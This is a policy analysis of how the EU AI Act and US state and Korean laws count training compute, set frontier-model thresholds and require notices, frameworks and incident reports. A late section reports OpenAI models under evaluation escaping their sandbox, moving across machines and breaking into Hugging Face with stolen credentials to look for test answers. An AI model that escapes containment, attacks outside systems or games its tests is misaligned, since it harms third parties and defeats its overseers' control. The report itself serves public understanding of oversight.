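The Commission's indicator for a general-purpose model, 10^23 FLOP, uses a different definition of training compute from the 10^25 threshold. It counts only computing that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. A model trained with 8×10^22 FLOP on data that took another 5×10^22 FLOP to generate is therefore below the indicator, even though the total is 1.3×10^23.

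The number comes from the Act's preamble, which treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. To turn this into FLOP, the European Commission estimated the training compute of eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, and got results from 7.5×10^22 to 6.5×10^23. Because training compute depends on the amount of data as much as on size, the model with the most parameters came out below 10^23 and the one with the fewest came out above it. The smaller model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and the larger on 3.3 trillion.

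Training compute can also mislead about what a model does. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not a general-purpose model because it can only transcribe speech, even though it produces text and exceeds the indicative compute threshold.

### Models built from other models

Distillation makes the count harder because most of the computing may have gone into a different model. Suppose a company uses 5×10^25 FLOP to train a large model, then trains a small one on its outputs. Training the small model takes 2×10^24 FLOP, and generating the outputs takes another 10^24. Under the Commission's list of exceptions, the large model's training need not count, so the small model's total is 3×10^24 FLOP.

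The law firm's blog Technology's Legal Edge gives a different reading of the guidelines, in which a smaller variant still qualifies as a general-purpose model if the larger original met the test, because the original's compute counts too. The guidelines give this some support. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main pre-training run as part of the same model's life, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. If the small model is a later stage of the large one, it belongs in the systemic-risk class whatever its own total. The guidelines do not make clear whether this applies when a company distils its own model. When a company distils someone else's, the list of exceptions is the more natural guide.

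A developer that combines the weights of several models, or starts training from existing weights, must count the computing used to produce those weights.

Under the European Commission's indicator, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model, and so responsible for it, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The threshold is relative because training on the same extra data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed threshold would make the modifier of a large model a provider after a smaller change. If the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the modified one is too. Otherwise, the modifier's duties cover only the modification.

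A modifier that doesn't know how much compute the original took, and can't estimate it, uses a third of the legal threshold instead. That is 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model in the systemic-risk class and 3.3×10^22 for other general-purpose models. If the original took 9×10^25, a modifier that knew this could use 3×10^25 for further training, nine times the fallback figure, so modifiers have a good reason to ask the original provider for the number. The Commission expects few modifications to reach a third at present.

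California's statute assigns responsibility differently. Suppose company A trains a model with 9×10^25 FLOP and company B continues training it with another 3.5×10^25. In the EU, B becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model because it has used more than one third of A's total. In California, the combined 1.25×10^26 appears to make the result a frontier model, since the count includes the original run. However, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing on the model to meet the frontier-model threshold. Neither company meets that test, so on a literal reading neither has a frontier developer's duties for the model.

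The EU has a smaller version of the same problem. If A uses 8×10^24 operations and B adds 2.2×10^24, the model passes 10^25, but B's addition is less than a third of A's compute and A had no part in the modification. With two companies, this gap ends at about 1.33×10^25, while California's extends to almost 2×10^26. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission can depart from it in a particular case.

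### How exact the figure must be

EU providers may estimate their total from hardware use, from the model's size and data (the two methods in the first section), or in any other way. The true figure must, in the provider's best judgement, be within 30% of the estimate. The provider must also document its assumptions.

That margin is wide enough to change whether the invented model is counted as above the EU threshold. Its true EU total is 1.2×10^25, but an estimate of 9.3×10^24 would be within 30%. A provider is not allowed to use the lower figure if it believes the higher one, but it could easily estimate the lower figure before training, when it has to guess how much reinforcement learning the model will need.

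The guidelines do not specify whether a combined multiplication and addition is one operation or two, but it counts as two in both of the Commission's formulas. The factor of six depends on that convention, which manufacturers also use for peak speeds. A provider whose software counts it as one operation would therefore be well outside the 30% margin.

The two methods also differ in whether they count repeated calculations. To save memory, developers often delete the intermediate results of the forward step and calculate them again during the backward step. Repeating the whole forward step adds two FLOP to the usual six for each parameter and token, an increase of one third. The Commission lets providers leave out these repeated calculations. A total based on chip-hours includes them unless the provider subtracts them, and a total based on model size and data never includes them.

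California's statute specifies no method for counting computing and no margin of error. It counts both integer and floating-point operations, while the EU threshold counts only floating-point operations. The Commission counts these equally, whatever their numerical precision.

### Computing spent on using a model

None of the thresholds counts the computing that a model uses to answer people. The EU's preamble limits the total to work done to improve a model before deployment, and California's list includes only training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared several regimes, including the EU Act and Biden's revoked order, and found that none based a duty on the computing used to run a model.

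Lawmakers had a reasonable case for leaving out the computing spent on using a model. Unlike a training total, it grows for as long as people keep asking questions, so a threshold that included it would mostly measure the model's popularity. A model with 400 billion parameters uses about 8×10^11 FLOP to process one token when answering a question. At 100,000 tokens per answer, it would use 10^25 FLOP after 125 million answers.

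The omission matters most for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The reinforcement learning that teaches them to do this counts as training, but the computing they use to produce the working does not, even though it can help a model perform like a larger one. Ansari suggests that an ability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might need only 10^24 in one that uses more computing for each answer. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but even a much smaller effect would matter for a model just under a threshold.

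The EU does count the same operations when they produce training data. If a developer has a model write a million solutions and trains a new model on the best of them, the computing for all million counts toward the new model's total, though it would not if users had requested the solutions. It is less clear whether the computing counts when a company later trains on its chatbot's answers to users. Those answers are private and a model wrote them, so the rule on synthetic data seems to cover them. The 125 million long answers above would then add 10^25 FLOP to the next model's total, enough to reach the threshold before any training. The Commission gives no example of this kind, and it may not have intended the result.

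Ansari would keep training thresholds but add separate controls on use, such as having the companies that run a model monitor and limit its use. He lists twenty such mechanisms and judges that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products, though none would be adequate against a state that runs the model itself. The ratings are largely his own, since a second rater checked only seven of the twenty.

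### What an outsider can check

All of these totals come from the developers. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK had no independent technical means of verifying reported compute.

Public information rarely shows whether a model near a threshold has passed it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can count its parameters, but the weights do not show how many tokens it was trained on or how much synthetic data the developer generated and rejected. Even the most certain of Epoch AI's three grades of estimate would place the invented model between 4×10^24 and 3.6×10^25, a range too wide to show whether it passed 10^25.

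Regulators could in principle get a better figure from the chips. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging. Ansari considers them weak against an owner who wants to cheat. He cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

Even a perfect meter would record only how many operations a chip performed, while the EU's rules also depend on what the operations were for. A meter would show the same 3×10^24 FLOP whether a developer had generated useful training data or run a failed experiment, but only the compute used to generate the data would count. An inspector would need the developer's logs, and probably some explanation from its engineers, to tell the two apart.

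The Commission has some access of this kind. Providers must keep technical documentation of a model's computing resources and energy consumption, which the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The energy figure is a rough check on the reported computing, since a large training run uses a predictable amount of electricity. So far the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, and it expects to use its formal powers where those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

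The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the state's definition of "frontier model". It must consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a model is covered, and it must favour simple definitions that a developer can apply before training. Counting the computing used to generate synthetic data, as the EU does, would bring the two laws closer, but outsiders could hardly check that figure.

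## What must a developer report, to whom and when?

The EU requires a developer to tell the authorities that a model will cross its threshold, usually before training starts. California, New York and Illinois do not require this notice. They rely on documents that developers publish, reports of accidents, and confidential summaries of the risks from models in internal use. None of these regimes requires official approval before a training run.

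A hypothetical training run illustrates the differences. Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue decides on 1 March 2027 to train its first model above 10^26 FLOP. It plans to use 2×10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs about 3.5×10^24 FLOP a day. If training starts on 1 May, the run passes 10^25 FLOP on 3 May and 10^26 FLOP on 29 May, and ends on 27 June. The company uses the model internally over the summer and releases it in Europe, the United States and South Korea on 1 September.

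### The EU's two-week notice

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the condition for systemic risk or the provider learns that it will. In its guidelines, the Commission expects companies to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run, so a provider usually learns that its model will meet the condition before it does. The example company made its estimate on 1 March, so it must notify the Commission by 15 March, almost seven weeks before training begins.

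This date is somewhat flexible because the guidelines require the estimate only by the start of the run. A company that put off its calculation until 30 April could claim to have until 14 May to report, when it would have finished more than a fifth of the training. That claim would be hard to defend if the company had reserved 100,000 chips in March.

A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 has to keep tracking its actual and expected compute throughout the model's life. If it later decides on more reinforcement learning than planned, the two-week notification period starts when it knows the extra training will take the model over the threshold.

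The notice can be short. In its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission asks for the estimated compute to two significant figures and a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. The guidelines allow an error of 30%, so the second figure means little. For example, a company could report 2.0×10^26 for a model whose true total was 2.5×10^26. Under the guidelines, providers send notices to the AI Office, which has practical guidance on how to submit them. The Act requires the Commission to keep trade secrets and other business information confidential.

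A company that never makes its model available in the EU is not a provider under the Act. If the example company used its model only internally, it would probably not have to notify the Commission, however much compute it had used.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, sixteen months after the duty to notify began, the Commission does not appear to have published one. Companies that were already training or planning such a model on 2 August 2025 had to notify the Commission within two weeks, so it should have had notices since August 2025. Without a list, outsiders can't tell which models the Commission classifies as systemic-risk, or whether any provider has persuaded it not to classify a model that way.

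### Contesting the presumption

A provider that contests the presumption sends its arguments with its notice, and these must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The most promising argument is that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it falls short of the most advanced models. The European Commission wants benchmark results as evidence, or forecasts of them if the model does not exist yet. It also strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's size, training data and expected use of tools.

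The Commission lets weak models leave the class, but it does not accept safety measures as a reason to remove strong ones. In its view, a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, which its provider must keep assessing.

The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so the example company, at twenty times the threshold, has little chance of success. A model just above the threshold has a better chance, which should improve each year. The guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as a standard that rises with the most advanced models, so a model trained with 1.2×10^25 FLOP falls further behind as those models improve, even though the threshold stays the same.

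Timing limits the procedure's usefulness. The provider submits its arguments with a notice that is often due before training, when it can only forecast what its model will do. Submitting them does not suspend the provider's duties, and Article 52 sets no deadline for a decision. The provider must therefore prepare to comply even if it expects its arguments to succeed. Before a rejection, it may see the draft decision, inspect its file and respond.

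If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the additional duties end when the Commission informs it. The provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later under the criteria in the Act's annex.

A provider that fails to notify also faces designation and a possible fine, and its duties apply from when the model met the condition. The Commission may hear of such a model from its panel of 60 independent experts, or from staff through the whistleblower channel described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of models designated under the annex can ask for a reassessment after six months, with new reasons, and again six months after a refusal. The annex's criteria will probably stay broad for now. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission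 sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reports that an internal document listed further rules on them among the work the Commission had put off.

### The American proposal for quarterly reports

The US came close to having its own advance notice requirement. After Biden's executive order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing powerful models. That September, the bureau's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed a permanent reporting system.

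Companies would have emailed the Bureau every quarter, on 15 January, April, July and October, if they were carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months. Owners of computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second would have reported too, though the proposal counted only clusters with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second, up from 100 in the order. The Bureau would then have sent questions, which the company had 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover:

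- current and planned training, and the physical and digital security around it
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and what the company did about them
- other matters of safety, reliability or national security

A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters before it could stop reporting. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time and that the survey would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. The bureau also stated that a combined multiplication and addition counts as two operations, which the EU guidelines leave readers to infer.

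In the example, the company would have reported its plan to the Bureau on 15 April, a month after its EU notice. Because the American dates were fixed, a fast run could have ended before its report was due. If the company had made its decision on 20 April, the EU notice would have been due by 4 May and the American report on 15 July, more than two weeks after training ended. The EU notice gives a number and a method, but the Bureau would have received far more information, including answers about weight security and test results.

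The Bureau based the rule on the needs of the defence industry, and the Defense Production Act would have kept the answers confidential. The Bureau took comments until 11 October 2024 but had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order.

### Statements and frameworks in the US states

The closest equivalent to advance notice in US law today is the disclosure statement that large frontier developers must file in New York. Under Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, they must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. The Senate's text of the Illinois bill, from the Illinois General Assembly, requires a similar statement, with a fee, from 1 January 2027. The example company must file before 1 May if any of its work takes place in these states. But the statement registers the developer for two years rather than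 giving notice of a particular model, so an established company might start several runs under one filing.

California requires no such filing. The company becomes a large frontier developer there on 1 May, when it starts the run, and must then publish a safety framework. The statute has no grace period for newly covered developers.

In California, a large developer's framework describes how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it responds if so, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights. The state lets each company set its own thresholds for danger. A large developer can be penalized for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Large developers must review their frameworks every year, and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

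Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks required in the two states as identical. Both must cover the same ten topics, but New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A framework written for New York should therefore meet California's requirement, but a general one written for California might fall short in New York. Illinois uses California's wording.

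The EU's counterpart is in its voluntary 2025 Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed and Meta declined to sign. A signatory must complete a safety and security framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. If the example company notifies the Commission on 15 March, its framework is due by 12 April, and it must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days after that.

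Providers that don't sign the Code have the same legal duties but can't rely on it to show compliance. The European Commission expects them to report the measures they take instead, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

### Between training and release

By the end of June the company has a finished model that only its own staff can use. Such a model can already cause harm, for instance if it evades its developer's controls. The three states require large frontier developers to send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer picks the alternative schedule and informs the Office of Emergency Services. An alternative schedule needs the agreement of an office in the state's financial regulator in New York, and of the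 emergency management agency in Illinois.

The duty covers "any assessment", so it applies only if the company has made one. California requires the company's framework to explain how it assesses internal risks, so having no assessment to send would be awkward. When there is an assessment, the state receives only a summary in the company's words, without the underlying tests.

The American states require the company to publish a transparency report on release day, 1 September. The basic report, which every frontier developer must publish, covers only the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. The company can put all this in the document, often called a system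 card, that many developers already publish with a new model. It can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains the redactions and keeps the full text for five years.

Nothing on California's list requires the company to publish its compute figure. The EU receives the figure but keeps it confidential, so the number that decides whether these laws apply can stay private under both systems.

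A signatory of the EU's Code must also give the AI Office a model report by the day of release, setting out the risks it examined, the results and why it considers the risks acceptable. A company acting in good faith may send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. Much of this goes beyond what the American summaries require, but the public may see only a shortened version.

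If the company's system meets all three of South Korea's conditions, its report to the science ministry covers risks it has already assessed and reduced, rather than its plans for doing so. The ministry would therefore probably hear from the company later than the Commission does. The company must also have a system for monitoring and responding to accidents.

### When something goes wrong

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in nearly the same words but set different reporting deadlines. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident. New York and Illinois give it 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which may be before it has finished investigating. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must warn an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours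 in all three states.

EU law requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The EU and US states differ more over what counts as an incident than over how quickly it must be reported.

Suppose hackers copy the example company's weights in October and nobody is hurt. The European Commission counts the theft of a model's weights as a serious incident, and the Code allows five days to report it. In California, New York and Illinois, unauthorised access to the weights must be reported only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the company would not have to report this theft there.

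The states require a report if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside any test meant to provoke this, and the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The EU definition requires harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment, so deception alone would probably not meet it.

Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests in all three states, though officials may share incident reports with other parts of government. The public gets an annual report with anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because each state has only a few large developers, officials may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep the report anonymous.

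### Penalties

The EU's maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be about $600 million for the example company. The Commission can also demand information, test the model, and order the provider to withdraw it from the market.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of the company's revenue. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the State Senate's bill text. Davis Wright Tremaine reports the same amounts for Illinois and notes that only the attorney general can sue there. South Korea's maximum is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The American and Korean penalties are small for a company that spends over $100 million on a training run, so the main deterrent is the embarrassment of being publicly found in breach.

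### Which reports could serve everywhere

The table follows the example in time order.

| When | Report | Regime | Recipient | Could one version serve elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 15 March 2027 | Notice of crossing 10^25 | EU | AI Office | No counterpart in force |
| By 12 April | Safety and security framework | EU Code | AI Office | Largely |
| 15 April | Quarterly notice of planned run | US proposal of 2024, never in force | Commerce Department | |
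| Before 1 May | Disclosure statement and payment | New York, Illinois | Financial regulator; emergency management agency | No, each state sets its own form |
| From 1 May | Published safety framework | California, New York; Illinois from 2028 | Public | Yes, if written for New York |
| Every three months | Summary of internal-use risk | California, New York, Illinois | State offices | Yes, among the states |
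| By 1 September | Transparency report | California, New York, Illinois | Public | Yes, with machine-readable summaries |
| By 1 September | Model report | EU Code | AI Office | In part |
| After assessing risks | Results of risk management | South Korea | Science ministry | In part |
| 24 hours to 15 days after an incident | Incident report | All three states; EU | State offices; AI Office | Among the states, but not with the EU |
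| Yearly from 2028 | Independent audit | Illinois | Public, with redactions | No counterpart |

A company could write one safety framework for the EU and the three states if it met the strictest requirement on each topic. It could give the AI Office the full text and publish a redacted version. One transparency report would also satisfy the three states if its risk summaries were machine-readable. Only Illinois requires that format, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

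The simplest policy for incident reports is to meet New York's 72-hour deadline everywhere in the United States. New York and California ask for much the same facts: the date, why the event qualifies and a short description. A report ready within 72 hours therefore also meets California's 15-day deadline. Developers need to decide separately whether to report to the EU, because an event can qualify under EU law but not under state law, or the reverse.

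Under the state laws, a federal incident report could also take the place of a state one. California and New York may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with incident rules at least as strict as their own. A developer that follows the designated standard meets the state's requirement, and one that breaks it violates state law. Illinois also requires the federal standard to match its rules on risk assessment and independent audits. A designated standard need not be binding federal law, so a voluntary federal scheme could in principle qualify if its written standards were strict enough. None of the three states accepts an EU report in the same way.

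## Which models do 10^25 and 10^26 cover?

By mid-2025, about 33 publicly known models had used at least 10^25 FLOP in training, and probably two of them had used more than 10^26. Both counts have risen since, but developers don't publish exact totals. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, including some that had advanced the frontier. California's 10^26 threshold therefore misses some frontier models, while the EU's 10^25 threshold covers a growing number that are well behind the frontier.

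### The counts

Epoch AI's full list of models at or above 10^25 dates from mid-2025 and contains 33 models from twelve developers. Seven of the developers were American, and the others were ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei in China, Mistral in France and Aramco in Saudi Arabia. To find the models, Epoch AI's staff checked new releases from developers with enough chips for large runs, the top of the main benchmarks and leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They did not count fine-tuned versions separately. They also named 22 models that they thought were below 10^25 but could not rule out.

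Many of the 33 entries are guesses. Only nine are in Epoch AI's most precise grade, and eight have no number, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Where a developer had published too little, Epoch AI often estimated compute from test scores. It plotted scores against compute for models with known totals, found the compute that matched the new model's score, and took the median over several tests. When it tried this on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5×10^25 when the true total was 7.9×10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

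An error of that size matters because nine of the 25 models with a compute figure are close to the threshold, at less than 2×10^25. One of them, Inflection-2.5, is on the list because of an assumption. Its developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which comes to 8.4×10^24 on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI rounded this up to 10^25 because the model outperformed its predecessor, which had used that much.

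Only two models on the list exceed 10^26. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6×10^26, a fairly precise estimate. It puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5×10^26, but thinks the true total could be anywhere from 5×10^25 to 2×10^26.

Any count of models above 10^25 for December 2026 is an extrapolation. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* shows about two new models a month passing 10^25 in 2024. If that rate had stayed the same after June 2025, the total would now be about 70. The actual total is probably higher, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had 17 times as much computing power at the end of 2025 as two years earlier.

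Two forecasts from spring 2025 look further ahead.

| Source | What it counts | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, mid-2025 list | Publicly known models | 33, with 22 more uncertain | 2 |
| Epoch AI, May 2025 projection | Notable models from a new training run | | About 30 by the start of 2027; 235 by 2030 |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, April 2025 | Foundation models | 103–306 by the end of 2028 | 45–148 by the end of 2028 |

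Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of each year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of runs, then assumes the year's other models will be distributed below it as in the past. It counts "notable" models, meaning those that are highly cited, widely used, expensive or the best of their time. In its main scenario, the number above 10^26 roughly doubles each year between 2027 and 2030, reaching about 120 at the end of 2028. That is within the range in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, but both forecasts extend similar trends and could be wrong for the same reason.

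Epoch AI's nearer forecast, of 30 models by the start of 2027, already looks doubtful. The low scenario is 10 and the high one is 80, and the main scenario assumes that the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year. If other developers have been training the way Anthropic describes, the low scenario may turn out closer.

### What a factor of ten means in time

If training compute grows g-fold each year, it is g^t times as large after t years. It has grown tenfold when g^t = 10, so the time between the two thresholds is

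t = ln 10 / ln g years

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, puts growth for the leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the formula gives 2.30 / 1.61 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months. Epoch AI elsewhere gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, which corresponds to 20 to 15 months.

Growth of fivefold a year fits the history up to early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, was trained with 2.1×10^25 FLOP. Grok-3 came out 23 months later and used about 22 times as much compute, which matches fivefold annual growth over that period.

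After that the fit gets worse. xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5×10^26 FLOP, and in 2026 Epoch AI still described it as the largest known run. At fivefold growth a year, the largest run should have reached about 5×10^27 by December 2026. Either some developer has done such a run without disclosing it, or the largest runs are growing more slowly than before. There is some support for the second explanation. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in 2025 that he did not expect a new pre-training run of 10^27 before 2027, because it would tie up too many of a company's chips for months. So 17 months is a long-run average, and the interval has probably been longer lately.

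The formula also describes only the leading companies, whose budgets are growing fast. A developer with a fixed budget gets more compute each year only because chips improve. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate a tenfold increase takes nearly six years, compared with a year and a half for a leading company. A university spin-off or mid-sized company that has reached a tenth of California's threshold could therefore stay outside the law for nearly six years.

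### Frontier models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outsiders generally overestimate the computing needed to train the company's Claude models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them far less, and that the models below 10^26 included some that had pushed the frontier of AI capabilities. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported his statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

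He published no total for any model. In a later post he said that the figure included reinforcement learning and other training after the main run, as backslashN (2026) reported in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Leaving out that training would have been the most obvious way for the numbers to be misleadingly low. It is still unclear whether Anthropic counted the computing used to generate synthetic data. The EU counts it, so a few of these models might be above 10^26 by the EU's method.

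In the same discussion Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training runs, guessed that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below 10^26, and possibly Opus 5.0 too, while Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 are above it. He had earlier put the Opus 4 series at about 3×10^26, but now guesses that Anthropic used half as many chips on it as he had thought. He also revised his estimate because of the number format. Older chips do roughly twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer that trains in the 16-bit format reaches a lower total in the same number of chip-hours. Because the laws count every operation equally, that developer is also less likely to cross the threshold.

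If Nesov is right, the 10^26 threshold still covers Anthropic's strongest models. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first among all models in mid-November. Mythos Preview found unknown flaws in every major operating system, according to the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for an August hearing. The threshold would then miss the models one step down, which companies sell widely and which were at the frontier a few months earlier. But this depends on an outsider's guess, and his previous guess was too high.

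A developer can be covered even when most of its models are not. Anthropic is presumably still a frontier developer in California, since "most" implies that some of its models exceed the threshold, so it keeps its company-wide duties, such as publishing a safety framework. But the duty to publish a report at release applies only to frontier models, and the statute also defines critical safety incidents in terms of frontier models. California's law would therefore not require a release report for most of the Claude models of 2026, and if one of them caused a death, Anthropic might have no duty under this law to tell the state. Anthropic publishes reports on its models anyway.

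Anthropic is probably not the only developer in this position. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less pre-training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI's low-precision estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4×10^25. If that is roughly right, GPT-5 passed 10^26 only if OpenAI used a lot of compute after pre-training. Transformer attributes the change to a shortage of chips and to the companies' finding that extra reinforcement learning improved a model more cheaply than a larger pre-training run did. Grok 4 had more pre-training than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, both smaller models.

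This may be temporary, and You expected the largest runs to start growing again as new data centres opened. Models trained with 10^27 FLOP would be far above both thresholds. McCandlish expects a lasting problem. He thinks capabilities could advance faster even if training runs do not grow much, because algorithms now produce much of the improvement and AI systems are doing more of the work of finding better ones. He added that a lower threshold, which Anthropic has supported since June, would probably affect his company more than most of its competitors. That makes the disclosure somewhat more credible, though Anthropic is also telling customers and investors that it trains more efficiently than its rivals.

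### Why California's law did not reach the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking. It had switched off the filters that normally block attacks on computers and isolated the models on a network whose only link to the internet was a service that fetched software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods. According to a Politico article that the Assembly's paper quotes, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. It detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI realised that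 its own test was the source.

California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this, because a report is due only if the developer, the model and the event all qualify.

OpenAI clearly qualifies as a large developer, since its revenue is many times the $500 million in the law.

One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol and another was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either, so it is unknown whether they exceed the 10^26 threshold. If both were below it, nothing they did could have been a critical safety incident under the statute.

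The event does not seem to qualify on any reading of the facts so far. The law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, which the Assembly's paper describes as more than $1 billion in damage. The only other rule that might apply covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. KQED reads the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading is debatable, because the law excludes tests designed to provoke the deception, and OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking of a different target. Even so, someone would have to show that the models deceived OpenAI, not just that they broke through its barriers, and that the deception materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The state said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue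 AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

So the incident definition was enough to exclude the break-in, and the compute threshold may also have excluded it. IT之家 reports that McCandlish blames reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving the incident outside regulation. He cannot have based this on OpenAI's figures, since he also says that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training data. A threshold of 10^25 in July would not have brought the break-in under the law without a broader definition of an incident. The broader definition would have been enough on its own if at least one of the models involved had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU counts harm to property as a serious incident, so a break-in at another company has a better chance of qualifying there.

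Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed the stricter one, SB 1047. That bill also used a 10^26 threshold, so it would have placed stronger duties on developers of the largest models without covering the Claude models that McCandlish described.

Before passing SB 53, the California legislature removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill to meet objections, according to a California Assembly analysis from September 2025. The same round of changes raised the revenue test for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

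### California's review

The break-in and others like it led Newsom to order a review of the state's AI safety laws. California's Government Operations Agency published the review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November 2026. The agency had consulted the state's emergency services office and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

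The official summary is in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The review recommends that the state:

- set baseline safety standards itself, for all AI companies, instead of leaving each company to write its own
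- require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment
- expand incident reporting
- make companies prepare verified ways to contain and shut down a model, and give the state power to order a shutdown in an emergency
- gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input

The summary contains no compute figure. Its largest change of scope is to apply the baseline standards to "all AI companies". Taken literally, that phrase covers developers of every size, so the 10^26 threshold would no longer determine who has those duties. Lawmakers would almost certainly have to narrow it, because independent testing at every stage would be expensive for a start-up that trains a small model for one purpose. They would then need some other test of who is covered. The review may well have been written with today's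 large developers in mind.

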